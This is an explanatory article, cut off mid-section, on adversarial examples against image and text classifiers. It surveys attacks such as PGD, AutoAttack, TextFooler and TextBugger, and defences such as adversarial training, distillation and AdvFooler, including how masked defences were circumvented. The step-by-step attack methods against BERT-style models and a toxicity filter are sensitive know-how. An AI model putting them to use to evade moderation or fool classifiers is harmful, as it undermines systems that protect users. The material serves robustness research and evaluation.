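# Defences against adversarial examples that add no inference-time cost, for image and text classifiers

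## Adversarial examples and the three costs of defending against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would not. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the object they show or film reviews by whether they are favourable. In an example from MIT lecture notes, a network that performs well on ordinary pictures labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after noise too faint for the eye to notice is added. Some altered images still cause errors after being printed and photographed again.

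Some defences add computation for every input, either to clean it or to classify many altered copies of it and take a vote. Others change only the training or the design of the network, so the classifier runs about as fast as an undefended one. Comparing defences requires an exact definition of the attack and a way to measure costs.

### Definitions

Suppose a classifier assigns an image x to its correct class, c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines a second image z as adversarial if it is within distance ε of x and the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than c. The number ε is the perturbation budget. A threat model specifies the budget, the distance measure, and what the attacker knows about the classifier.

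The usual distance for images is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change every value by up to eight steps, moving a value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128. The alternative, ℓ2, measures the total length of the change. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, over three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change one value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

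The attacker looks for the worst input within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximisation:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the budget

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The loss is an imperfect proxy for error, because a wrong prediction can have a lower loss than a right one. With four classes, a network that gives the correct class 30% and each of the others about 23% is right. A network that gives the correct class 40% and one other class 60% is wrong, but its loss is lower. Attacks still maximise the loss because, unlike a count of errors, it has a gradient to follow.

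Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a particular attack; papers on text classifiers call this accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy should be reported with the name of the attack, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

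### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack on images, which means that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through them. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The sign of the gradient indicates whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction, clips any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats:

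xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Π is the clipping, or projection. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the budget was 8 and the step 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the pixel value of 120 from the earlier example has a random start at 125. If the loss rises with the value, the first step brings it to 127. The second would bring it to 129, but clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient's sign then changes because the other pixels have moved, the next step lowers the value to 126. Each step changes all 3,072 values at once.

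An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε, and attacks that take more steps find more errors. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The attacker's knowledge mattered more than the number of steps. Accuracy stayed at 86.0% when the adversarial examples came from a separate copy of the network, trained only on ordinary images, so a paper that reported only this figure would make the defence look almost perfect.

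Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and reached very similar losses every time. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. But Croce and Hein found that PGD as commonly run, with a fixed step size, often levels off after a few iterations at a lower loss than a better-tuned search reaches. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a white-box attack called FAB, and a black-box attack called Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

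AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for image defences, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The choice of attack can still change which model appears more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, at a perturbation size of 4/255. Under a hundred steps of PGD, a defended convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, scored 48.4% and a small image transformer scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the transformer scored higher, with 43.1% against 42.4%.

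### From pixels to words

PGD relies on the fact that a small step in any direction from a valid image leads to another valid image, which is not true of text. A text classifier first turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient there too. But a step along that gradient usually ends at a point that matches no word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason image attacks do not carry over directly to text, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Taking the nearest real word is risky because it may mean something different. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) observe in *TextBugger* that "better" lies close to "worst" in some embeddings because the two words appear in similar sentences.

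Image attacks limit the distance between the altered image and the original. Any change to a word is visible, so text attacks instead require the altered text to score above some threshold on an automatic measure of shared meaning. The altered text should also read naturally and keep its label for a human reader.

Gradients are still useful for attacking text classifiers. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack called HotFlip that uses them to choose character or word substitutions. But gradients only roughly predict the effect of a change as large as replacing a whole word. Ren and colleagues attacked a network that had 86.55% clean accuracy on IMDB film reviews. Its accuracy fell to 37.43% when synonyms were chosen using a gradient estimate, and to 10.00% when the attack went through the text word by word and tried each synonym on the classifier.

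The paper's own attack, PWWS, replaces words with dictionary synonyms, starting with those that matter most to the classifier's decision and whose replacement most lowers its confidence in the correct label. It reduced accuracy to 5.50%. In one review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the label from positive, with 96.72% confidence, to negative, with 74.78%. "Laughable" is arguably less favourable than "funny", so the new label may be partly justified. Synonym attacks in general can change the meaning of a text in this way, whereas changing the pixels of a pig photograph by at most 8/255 does not change what it shows.

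TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, has become the usual test for text defences. It is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's scores for each class but none of its weights. It works as a loop:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the classifier, and record how far the score of the correct class falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out words such as "the" and "when".
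2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 close synonyms from an embedding built for finding synonyms, and keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence, discard it if the sentence's meaning score drops too low, and query the classifier with the rest.
4. If any candidate flips the label, take the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

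The loop is greedy because a 20-word sentence with 50 synonyms for each word has more than 10³⁴ variants, too many to query. In one of the paper's examples, a film review describes characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. Replacing those words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully" changes the classifier's label for the review.

TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review on average. The ranking step accounts for much of this drop, since accuracy was still 68.3% when the same share of words was chosen at random. Human judges gave original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time, so a minority of these adversarial examples probably changed the meaning for people too.

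TextBugger, from Li and colleagues, combines synonym swaps with small character edits, such as adding a space inside a word, dropping a letter, swapping two letters or replacing an "o" with a zero. These edits often turn an informative word into one outside the classifier's vocabulary. Newer text encoders are still vulnerable to these attacks. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested undefended models on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.54% to 6.59% under TextFooler and 28.08% under TextBugger, while the later DeBERTa's fell from 95.22% to 8.57% and 39.65%, respectively.

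Such numbers are hard to compare across papers because both the definition of attack success rate and the rules of the attack vary. The rate normally means the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors, which for BERT under TextFooler here is (91.54 − 6.59) / 91.54, or 92.8%. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all test inputs instead, and would give 85.0%. On news articles, Jin and colleagues report 12.5% accuracy for undefended BERT under TextFooler, while Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, report 36.8%. The later figure is higher because the paper used a milder threat model, which let the attack change at most 30% of the words and capped its queries.

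### Three costs

Defences act at different stages of building and using a classifier, so the computation they require also occurs at different stages. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) places the choice of a robust architecture before training, adversarial training during training, and the detection or cleaning of suspect inputs at inference, when the finished classifier handles new inputs. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples made afresh against the current network.

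Training compute is needed only once. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Using seven steps of PGD to find an adversarial example first raises that to eight of each, or roughly eight times the compute. On text, running a search like TextFooler's at every training step, with 166 queries per short review, would take far more compute, so most adversarial training on text perturbs the input in other ways.

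A classifier uses inference compute on every input for as long as it is in service. If a defence adds T units of computation in training and k units per input, it adds T + kN units in total after N inputs. Unless k is zero, kN exceeds T once N is large enough.

The remaining cost is lost clean accuracy, which papers on robustness tend to understate by not comparing defended models with ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 defended image models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their clean accuracy averaged 7.59 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, or 7.92 points below when only exact matches were counted. The average gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy,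 while the best ordinary models reach 99.5% clean accuracy.

A drop of a few points in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reaches 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so its errors on ordinary images rise from 4.8 to 12.7 per hundred. It makes these extra errors even if nobody attacks it.

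### What "no inference cost" means

Inference overhead is naturally measured in forward passes of the undefended model. A defence that changes only the weights adds strictly none, because the deployed classifier performs the same operations as before. Some defences add a few per cent, for instance by adding a little noise to the hidden layers or applying a trivial preprocessing step to the input. Heavier defences require multiple forward passes. Hoang and colleagues timed an example of each kind on BERT. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, added no time, their own noise-based AdvFooler added 2.6%, and SAFER, which votes over many altered copies of the text, took almost 24 times as long. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports that defences which adapt the input or the model during inference need at least twice as much computation as the underlying model, and sometimes 500 times as much.

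"The same architecture" is an important condition because increasing a network's size can also make it more robust. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful, while larger ones trained successfully. *RobustBench* (2020) restricts its leaderboard to models with a deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop inside it, which excludes many computationally heavy defences but admits very large networks. Its most robust CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's count is a WideResNet-94-16, which is 94 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. Replacing a small classifier with that one increases the computation for every image, even though the defence adds no step at inference. Larger networks are not always more robust, however. In the 2026 ImageNet measurements, a defended network with 28.6 million parameters kept 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack,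 slightly more than one with 103.8 million.

How much a slowdown matters depends on where the classifier runs. On a phone, each forward pass uses battery power and has to finish before the user notices a delay, so even a doubling may be too much. A content filter has to process every post, though nobody has tampered with nearly all of them. It is also a natural target. Li and colleagues altered one comment so that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, changed its rating from 92% toxic to 78% non-toxic. An operator who needs 100 servers for such a filter would need nearly 2,400 at SAFER's measured slowdown. A laboratory that classifies a few hundred images a day could accept the same slowdown without buying more machines.

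## Real robustness and blocked attacks

Measured robust accuracy does not distinguish inputs that have no adversarial example within the budget from inputs where the attack missed one. Gradient masking hides the signal that an attack follows but leaves the adversarial examples in place. It can take almost no effort, because changing the last layer may be enough to flatten the gradient. Removing the adversarial examples is much harder, because the network's decisions have to change in a region around every input.

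### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns the logits (the raw class scores, written z) into probabilities. It can include a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If one of two classes has a logit 4 higher than the other, its probability is 98.2% at T = 1, 59.9% at T = 10 and 51.0% at T = 100. The predicted label stays the same because temperature doesn't change the order of the classes.

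Defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced, uses this temperature in four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
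4. Deploy the second network at T = 1.

The defence requires one extra training run and adds no computation at inference. At T = 20, accuracy went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. The test attack changed up to 112 pixels in each image by a large amount to make the model assign it to a chosen class. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The defence also shrank some gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

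The paper argued that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input, and that the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. But the logits change during training. Training at T = 100 divides them by 100 before computing the loss, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

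Once the temperature is back at 1, nothing shrinks these logits. The lead of 4 in the two-class example becomes 400, which leaves the other class with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, and the original experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. PGD and FGSM use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient would not stop them, but a gradient of zero gives them no direction. This probably explains why Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, found that distillation also stopped FGSM.

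Carlini and Wagner changed the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax. The attacker computes gradients on this rescaled copy and gives the resulting images to the deployed network. Dividing all logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so the copy and the deployed network label every image identically and have the same adversarial examples. With two smaller changes to how it chose pixels, the attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of images to the attacker's chosen class by altering an average of 4.7% of their pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed to alter more pixels. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack on distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

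Their next attacks avoided the softmax altogether. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) searches for a small change that also minimises

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Here Z gives the logits and t is the attacker's target class. The function is positive while another class has a higher logit than t, and reaches zero when t ties for the highest. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until t's logit exceeds the others by that amount, which helps the example fool other models too. Larger logits scale this function up without making its gradient vanish, and the attacks succeeded on distilled networks every time. The paper also found that the softmax weakens gradients in undefended networks. The average gradient of the usual loss rose from about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of roughly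 half a million.

An attacker can also get around masked gradients by using gradients computed on another model. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a black-box version of FGSM that succeeded against rebuilt distilled networks, although Papernot and McDaniel had reported that distillation stopped FGSM.

On text, distillation did not block the attack. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) tested small convolutional networks trained on news articles and Amazon film reviews, with distillation temperatures from 10 to 40. The attack succeeded on 96.1% to 98.1% of inputs with distillation and on 98.2% to 98.4% without it. Fooling the distilled networks took slightly more word changes, 3.9 to 4.5 per news article instead of 3.5. Adversarial examples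 made for an undistilled network turned 32% to 34% of the distilled news classifiers' correct predictions into errors, compared with 37% for a retrained undistilled network. Distillation lowered clean accuracy on the film reviews from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%.

Soll and colleagues suggest that the attack still worked after distillation because it uses the gradient only to decide which words to change first. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor does not change that order. The attack was also more permissive than TextFooler because it could insert words typical of another class. For example, adding "Yukos", the name of an oil company, before "bloody nose" changed a basketball report's classification from "Sports" to "World". The high success rates partly reflect this loose threat model, but that applies equally to the networks with and without distillation.

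### Obfuscated gradients

Similar failures turned up in many other image defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as a case study in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They circumvented seven of nine. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for the effect that makes standard gradient-based attacks fail on such defences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three types:

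- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding pixel values is an example, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the prediction and ignore it when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence randomly changes the network or the input on each pass, so the gradient changes too. An attacker can average over many passes.
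- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. This is equivalent to an extremely deep network, through which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. An attacker can rewrite the search in terms of another variable, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Evaluating a model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so defences that add almost no compute at inference are more likely to have shattered or random gradients, or a saturated softmax, as in defensive distillation.

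### How temperature misleads text attacks

Masking can also stop attacks that never compute a gradient. TextFooler, for example, looks for word changes that lower the correct class's score. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made these drops almost undetectable by dividing a trained classifier's logits by a tiny temperature. This changed no predictions, so every adversarial example still existed, but DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews.

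Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit 3 higher than the other, which makes its probability 95.3%. Deleting an important word cuts the lead to 1 and the probability to 73.1%, while deleting an unimportant one cuts them only to 2.9 and 94.8%. At a temperature of 0.01 the three leads become 300, 100 and 290, and in 32-bit arithmetic all three probabilities round to exactly 1. TextFooler then cannot use them to rank the words, and the probabilities change only when a replacement flips the label.

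Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings on the ordinary and the overconfident model. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means identical order. Rounding is probably the main cause of the difference. With two classes, the predicted class's probability always rises with its lead over the other class, so exact arithmetic would preserve the ranking.

A very high temperature also misleads attacks, by bringing the predicted probabilities of both classes close to 50%. It had a smaller effect on Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy under TextFooler was 21.0%. On AG News, which has four classes, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 59.2% at a very high temperature and to 84.8% at a very low one.

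Developers can produce the same effect by accident. Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi-AT) is an adversarial training method that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of each input into one update. Raina and colleagues adapted it from images to text and measured 56.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, far higher than with other adversarial training methods. The resulting classifier was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction.

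They traced this confidence to one implementation detail, gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length. Updates therefore do not shrink as the loss approaches zero, which is probably why the logits keep growing. Without normalisation, the average confidence of DDi-AT fell from 99.97% to 96.98%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%.

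The table gives accuracy in per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, before and after the attacker corrects the temperature. The DeepWordBug attack edits characters. "PGD training" means adversarial training with PGD on the word embeddings.

| Classifier | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, corrected | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.11 | 20.05 |
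| Ordinary training, tiny temperature | 88.96 | 54.35 | 17.82 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 88.56 | 47.22 | 18.79 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 56.54 | 18.36 | 66.73 | 22.89 |
| PGD training | 88.24 | 19.92 | 19.90 | 26.05 | 26.10 |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 88.59 | 58.02 | 17.73 | 67.02 | 25.74 |

The corrected figures come from a simple procedure. The attacker collects a set of labelled, unaltered texts and finds the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit the labels:

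Tₐ = argmin over T of Σᵢ −log p(cᵢ | xᵢ; T)

Here cᵢ is the correct class of text xᵢ. Gradient descent can find Tₐ easily because Tₐ is a single number. The attacker divides the classifier's logits by Tₐ, runs TextFooler on this calibrated version, and submits the resulting texts to the original classifier. As with distillation, both versions have the same adversarial examples.

Calibration removed the false gains of overconfident classifiers but worked less well on underconfident ones. For those, Tₐ has to lie between 0 and 1, and gradient descent often failed to find a good value. Raina and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the temperature that makes an attack most effective:

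Tₐ = argmin over T of accuracy under attack(T)

Each evaluation runs a full DeepWordBug attack on the validation texts. Accuracy under attack falls and then rises as the temperature changes, so a standard one-dimensional search can narrow down the minimum. The search brought the high-temperature classifier's accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%, compared with 21.9% after calibration. But the search is much slower, and it sends many similar queries that an online service might notice. Calibration needs only the classifier's outputs on ordinary texts.

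Both methods need the logits. A service that returns only rounded probabilities hides some of this information, so an attacker might instead use adversarial examples made for another model. When Raina and colleagues tried TextFooler examples made for the ordinary classifier, DDi-AT still had 52.5% accuracy, only four points lower than under direct attack, so a transfer test alone would have missed most of the problem.

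Masking can also lead developers to choose the wrong settings. DDi-AT had 61.1% accuracy under the synonym attack PWWS when trained with three PGD steps per adversarial example, and 40.1% with seven. After calibration, the three-step version fell to 23.1% and the seven-step version to 31.2%, so a developer relying on the figures from before calibration would have chosen the less robust classifier. Raina and colleagues did find that raising the temperature during training produces gains that persist after calibration.

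### Adding noise to the hidden layers

AdvFooler, a defence from Hoang and colleagues, is designed to interfere with an attack's search. It needs no retraining and adds about 2.6% to running time. Each time the classifier processes a text, AdvFooler adds fresh Gaussian noise to the vectors passed between the classifier's layers. The developer increases the amount of noise until clean accuracy falls by a set amount, which was one percentage point in the experiments.

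Each query gets different noise, so the importance TextFooler measures for each word becomes random. Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small noise, the measured importance approximately follows a normal distribution centred on the original importance. The spread grows with the amount of noise and with how sensitive the score is to the hidden vectors. In one news article, the most important word appeared to change from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". The attack then uses its queries to look for synonyms of words that matter little.

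On IMDB film reviews, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1% and raised the average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. On AG News, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 50.1%. The classifier's confidence stayed about as reliable as before, so the gains do not come from extreme probabilities like those in Raina and colleagues' experiments.

But the noise is centred on zero, so an attacker can remove it by repeating each query and averaging the answers. Hoang and colleagues tested such an attack. Under the usual query limit, it did worse than plain TextFooler because it spent too many queries on repetition, and AG News accuracy stayed at 70.2%. With ten times as many queries, it reduced accuracy to 41.0%, removing about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain. The defence held up better on IMDB, where accuracy under TextBugger was 42.4% with the ordinary attack and 38.6% with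 averaging and ten times the queries. Undefended BERT scored 9.2%. Ten repetitions reduce random error only about threefold, so an attacker with a higher query limit would probably do better.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical use against AdvFooler. This is reasonable for some services. If a content filter limits each account to a few hundred queries, a defence that multiplies the number an attack needs may stop most attackers. The temperature trick offers much less protection, because an attacker with the logits can undo it without sending more queries per text.

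The argument is weaker if the attacker has many accounts or a copy of the model, or if one successful text can be reused. Hoang and colleagues also used the gradient-based HotFlip to attack BERT without noise, then tested the resulting texts on BERT with AdvFooler. Accuracy on AG News was 48.3% with AdvFooler and 37.7% without it. Some of the texts may have failed because they had only just crossed the boundary between classes and the noise pushed them back. An attacker could try to prevent this by continuing until the wrong class leads by a clear margin, which the parameter κ sets in Carlini and Wagner's attack. AdvFooler's benefit is therefore better stated as the number of extra queries an attacker needs than as robust accuracy.

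### Checks for a claim of robustness

Four checks can expose most of these problems:

1. **Adaptive attack.** The evaluator should design an attack around the defence. If a familiar attack fails, it is important to find out why, and Carlini and Wagner recommend looking for an argument that existing attacks cannot be adapted.
2. **Black-box and transfer attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. If accuracy is lower under a black-box or transferred attack, the white-box attack is not working properly. For text, the tests should include an attack that uses only the predicted label, because changing the temperature has no effect on it.
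3. **Rising budget.** Accuracy should keep falling as the attacker may change more. On images, a budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. A higher figure means that the attack is failing. Text has no equally simple limit, but evaluators can allow more changed words and more queries, which is especially important for randomised defences.
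4. **Calibrated temperature.** Raina and colleagues recommend calibrating every text classifier before attacking it, including those whose developers never set a temperature. If the classifier is underconfident, the slower search is also necessary.

These checks still average over ordinary test inputs, which can hide a model's weakest spots. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposed planting difficult examples, or canaries, in the training data. The auditor first trains a reference model and uses it to find training images close to a boundary between classes. The auditor then changes each image's label to the most likely wrong class and trains the defended model as usual. Finally, the auditor runs a PGD attack on every canary whose false label the model has learned, trying to restore the true label within the budget.

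Jung and Szyller replaced 1% of CIFAR-10's training images with canaries and tested three forms of adversarial training at 8/255. With the method of Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images, but PGD restored the true label of 91.1% of the learned canaries. A budget of 4/255 was enough to restore 61.1%. Two variants, MART and TRADES, had similar attack success rates (35.5% and 38.7%) but canary recovery rates of 88.6% and 64.3%.

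A high recovery rate is less alarming than a high attack success rate because the canaries are mislabelled images that the auditor chose for being near a boundary, and the attack moves them back to their correct class. The audit also requires retraining the model on altered data. Because it relies on PGD, a defence that masks gradients could block the recovery attack and appear strong, so the audit cannot replace the other checks.

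Jung and Szyller also audited two defences with certified robustness, which guarantees that no change smaller than a certified distance can alter a prediction. No attack restored a canary's label within that distance. For randomised smoothing, one of the two defences, the certified distance averaged 0.061 in ℓ2 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

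## Adversarial training on images

Adversarial training teaches a network to assign the original label to the worst altered version of each training image that an attack can find. It adds no computation at inference, but it requires more training compute and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers use it as a baseline for defences that need less training compute because it has withstood strong attacks better than any other defence that adds no computation at inference.

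### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. One update of the weights has four steps:

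1. Take a batch of images, such as 128, and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run k steps of PGD on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Change the weights to lower that loss, then discard the altered images.

The next batch needs new adversarial examples because the weights have changed, and the old examples may no longer produce the highest loss. Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the inner search finds the true maximum. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the shortcut is approximate too.

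Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, so a training update with a ten-step attack takes 11 of each. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for such an update at nine times that of an ordinary one. The figure is below 11 probably because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights.

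Training against a weaker attack takes less compute and lowers clean accuracy less, but it also gives less protection. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each version with AutoAttack at 8/255. The undefended network had 92.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Training with two PGD steps gave 83.8% clean and 42.3% robust accuracy, and training with ten steps gave 79.4% and 46.2%.

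Averaging the weights over the course of training improves robustness at almost no cost. After each update, the developer adds a small share of the new weights to a running average:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The averaged weights w̄ then replace the final ones. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, found that averaging raised the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.4%. A fair comparison with PGD training therefore has to use averaged weights for both methods.

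### TRADES

The min-max objective contains no unaltered images, so it gives developers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019 to provide one. It is based on splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that are close enough to a boundary between classes for an attack to push them across. For the network trained with ten PGD steps, natural error was 20.6% and boundary error was 33.2%, for a total robust error of 53.8%.

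TRADES gives each part its own term:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the altered image x′ differ from those for the original, and is zero when the two are identical. The second term does not use the label. It penalises any change in the prediction, and a larger β gives this penalty more weight.

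Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% after the attack. The first term of the TRADES loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.23. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total loss is 1.24. A network that gave the correct class 70% both before and after the attack would have a total loss of 0.36. TRADES therefore favours a less confident network whose predictions stay the same under attack, and some of the images on which confidence falls will be misclassified.

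In the tests by Teymourian and colleagues, TRADES was only slightly more robust than plain PGD training. On the small network, it had 78.5% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy, both within a point of the PGD figures. On the larger WideResNet-28, its robust accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 47.2% for PGD, but its clean accuracy was almost three points lower. The choice of objective mattered less in these tests than the number of attack steps.

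### Robust and non-robust features

One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that adversarial training stops the network from using some patterns that predict the label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made this argument using an artificial dataset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 · y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because the noise cancels out. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

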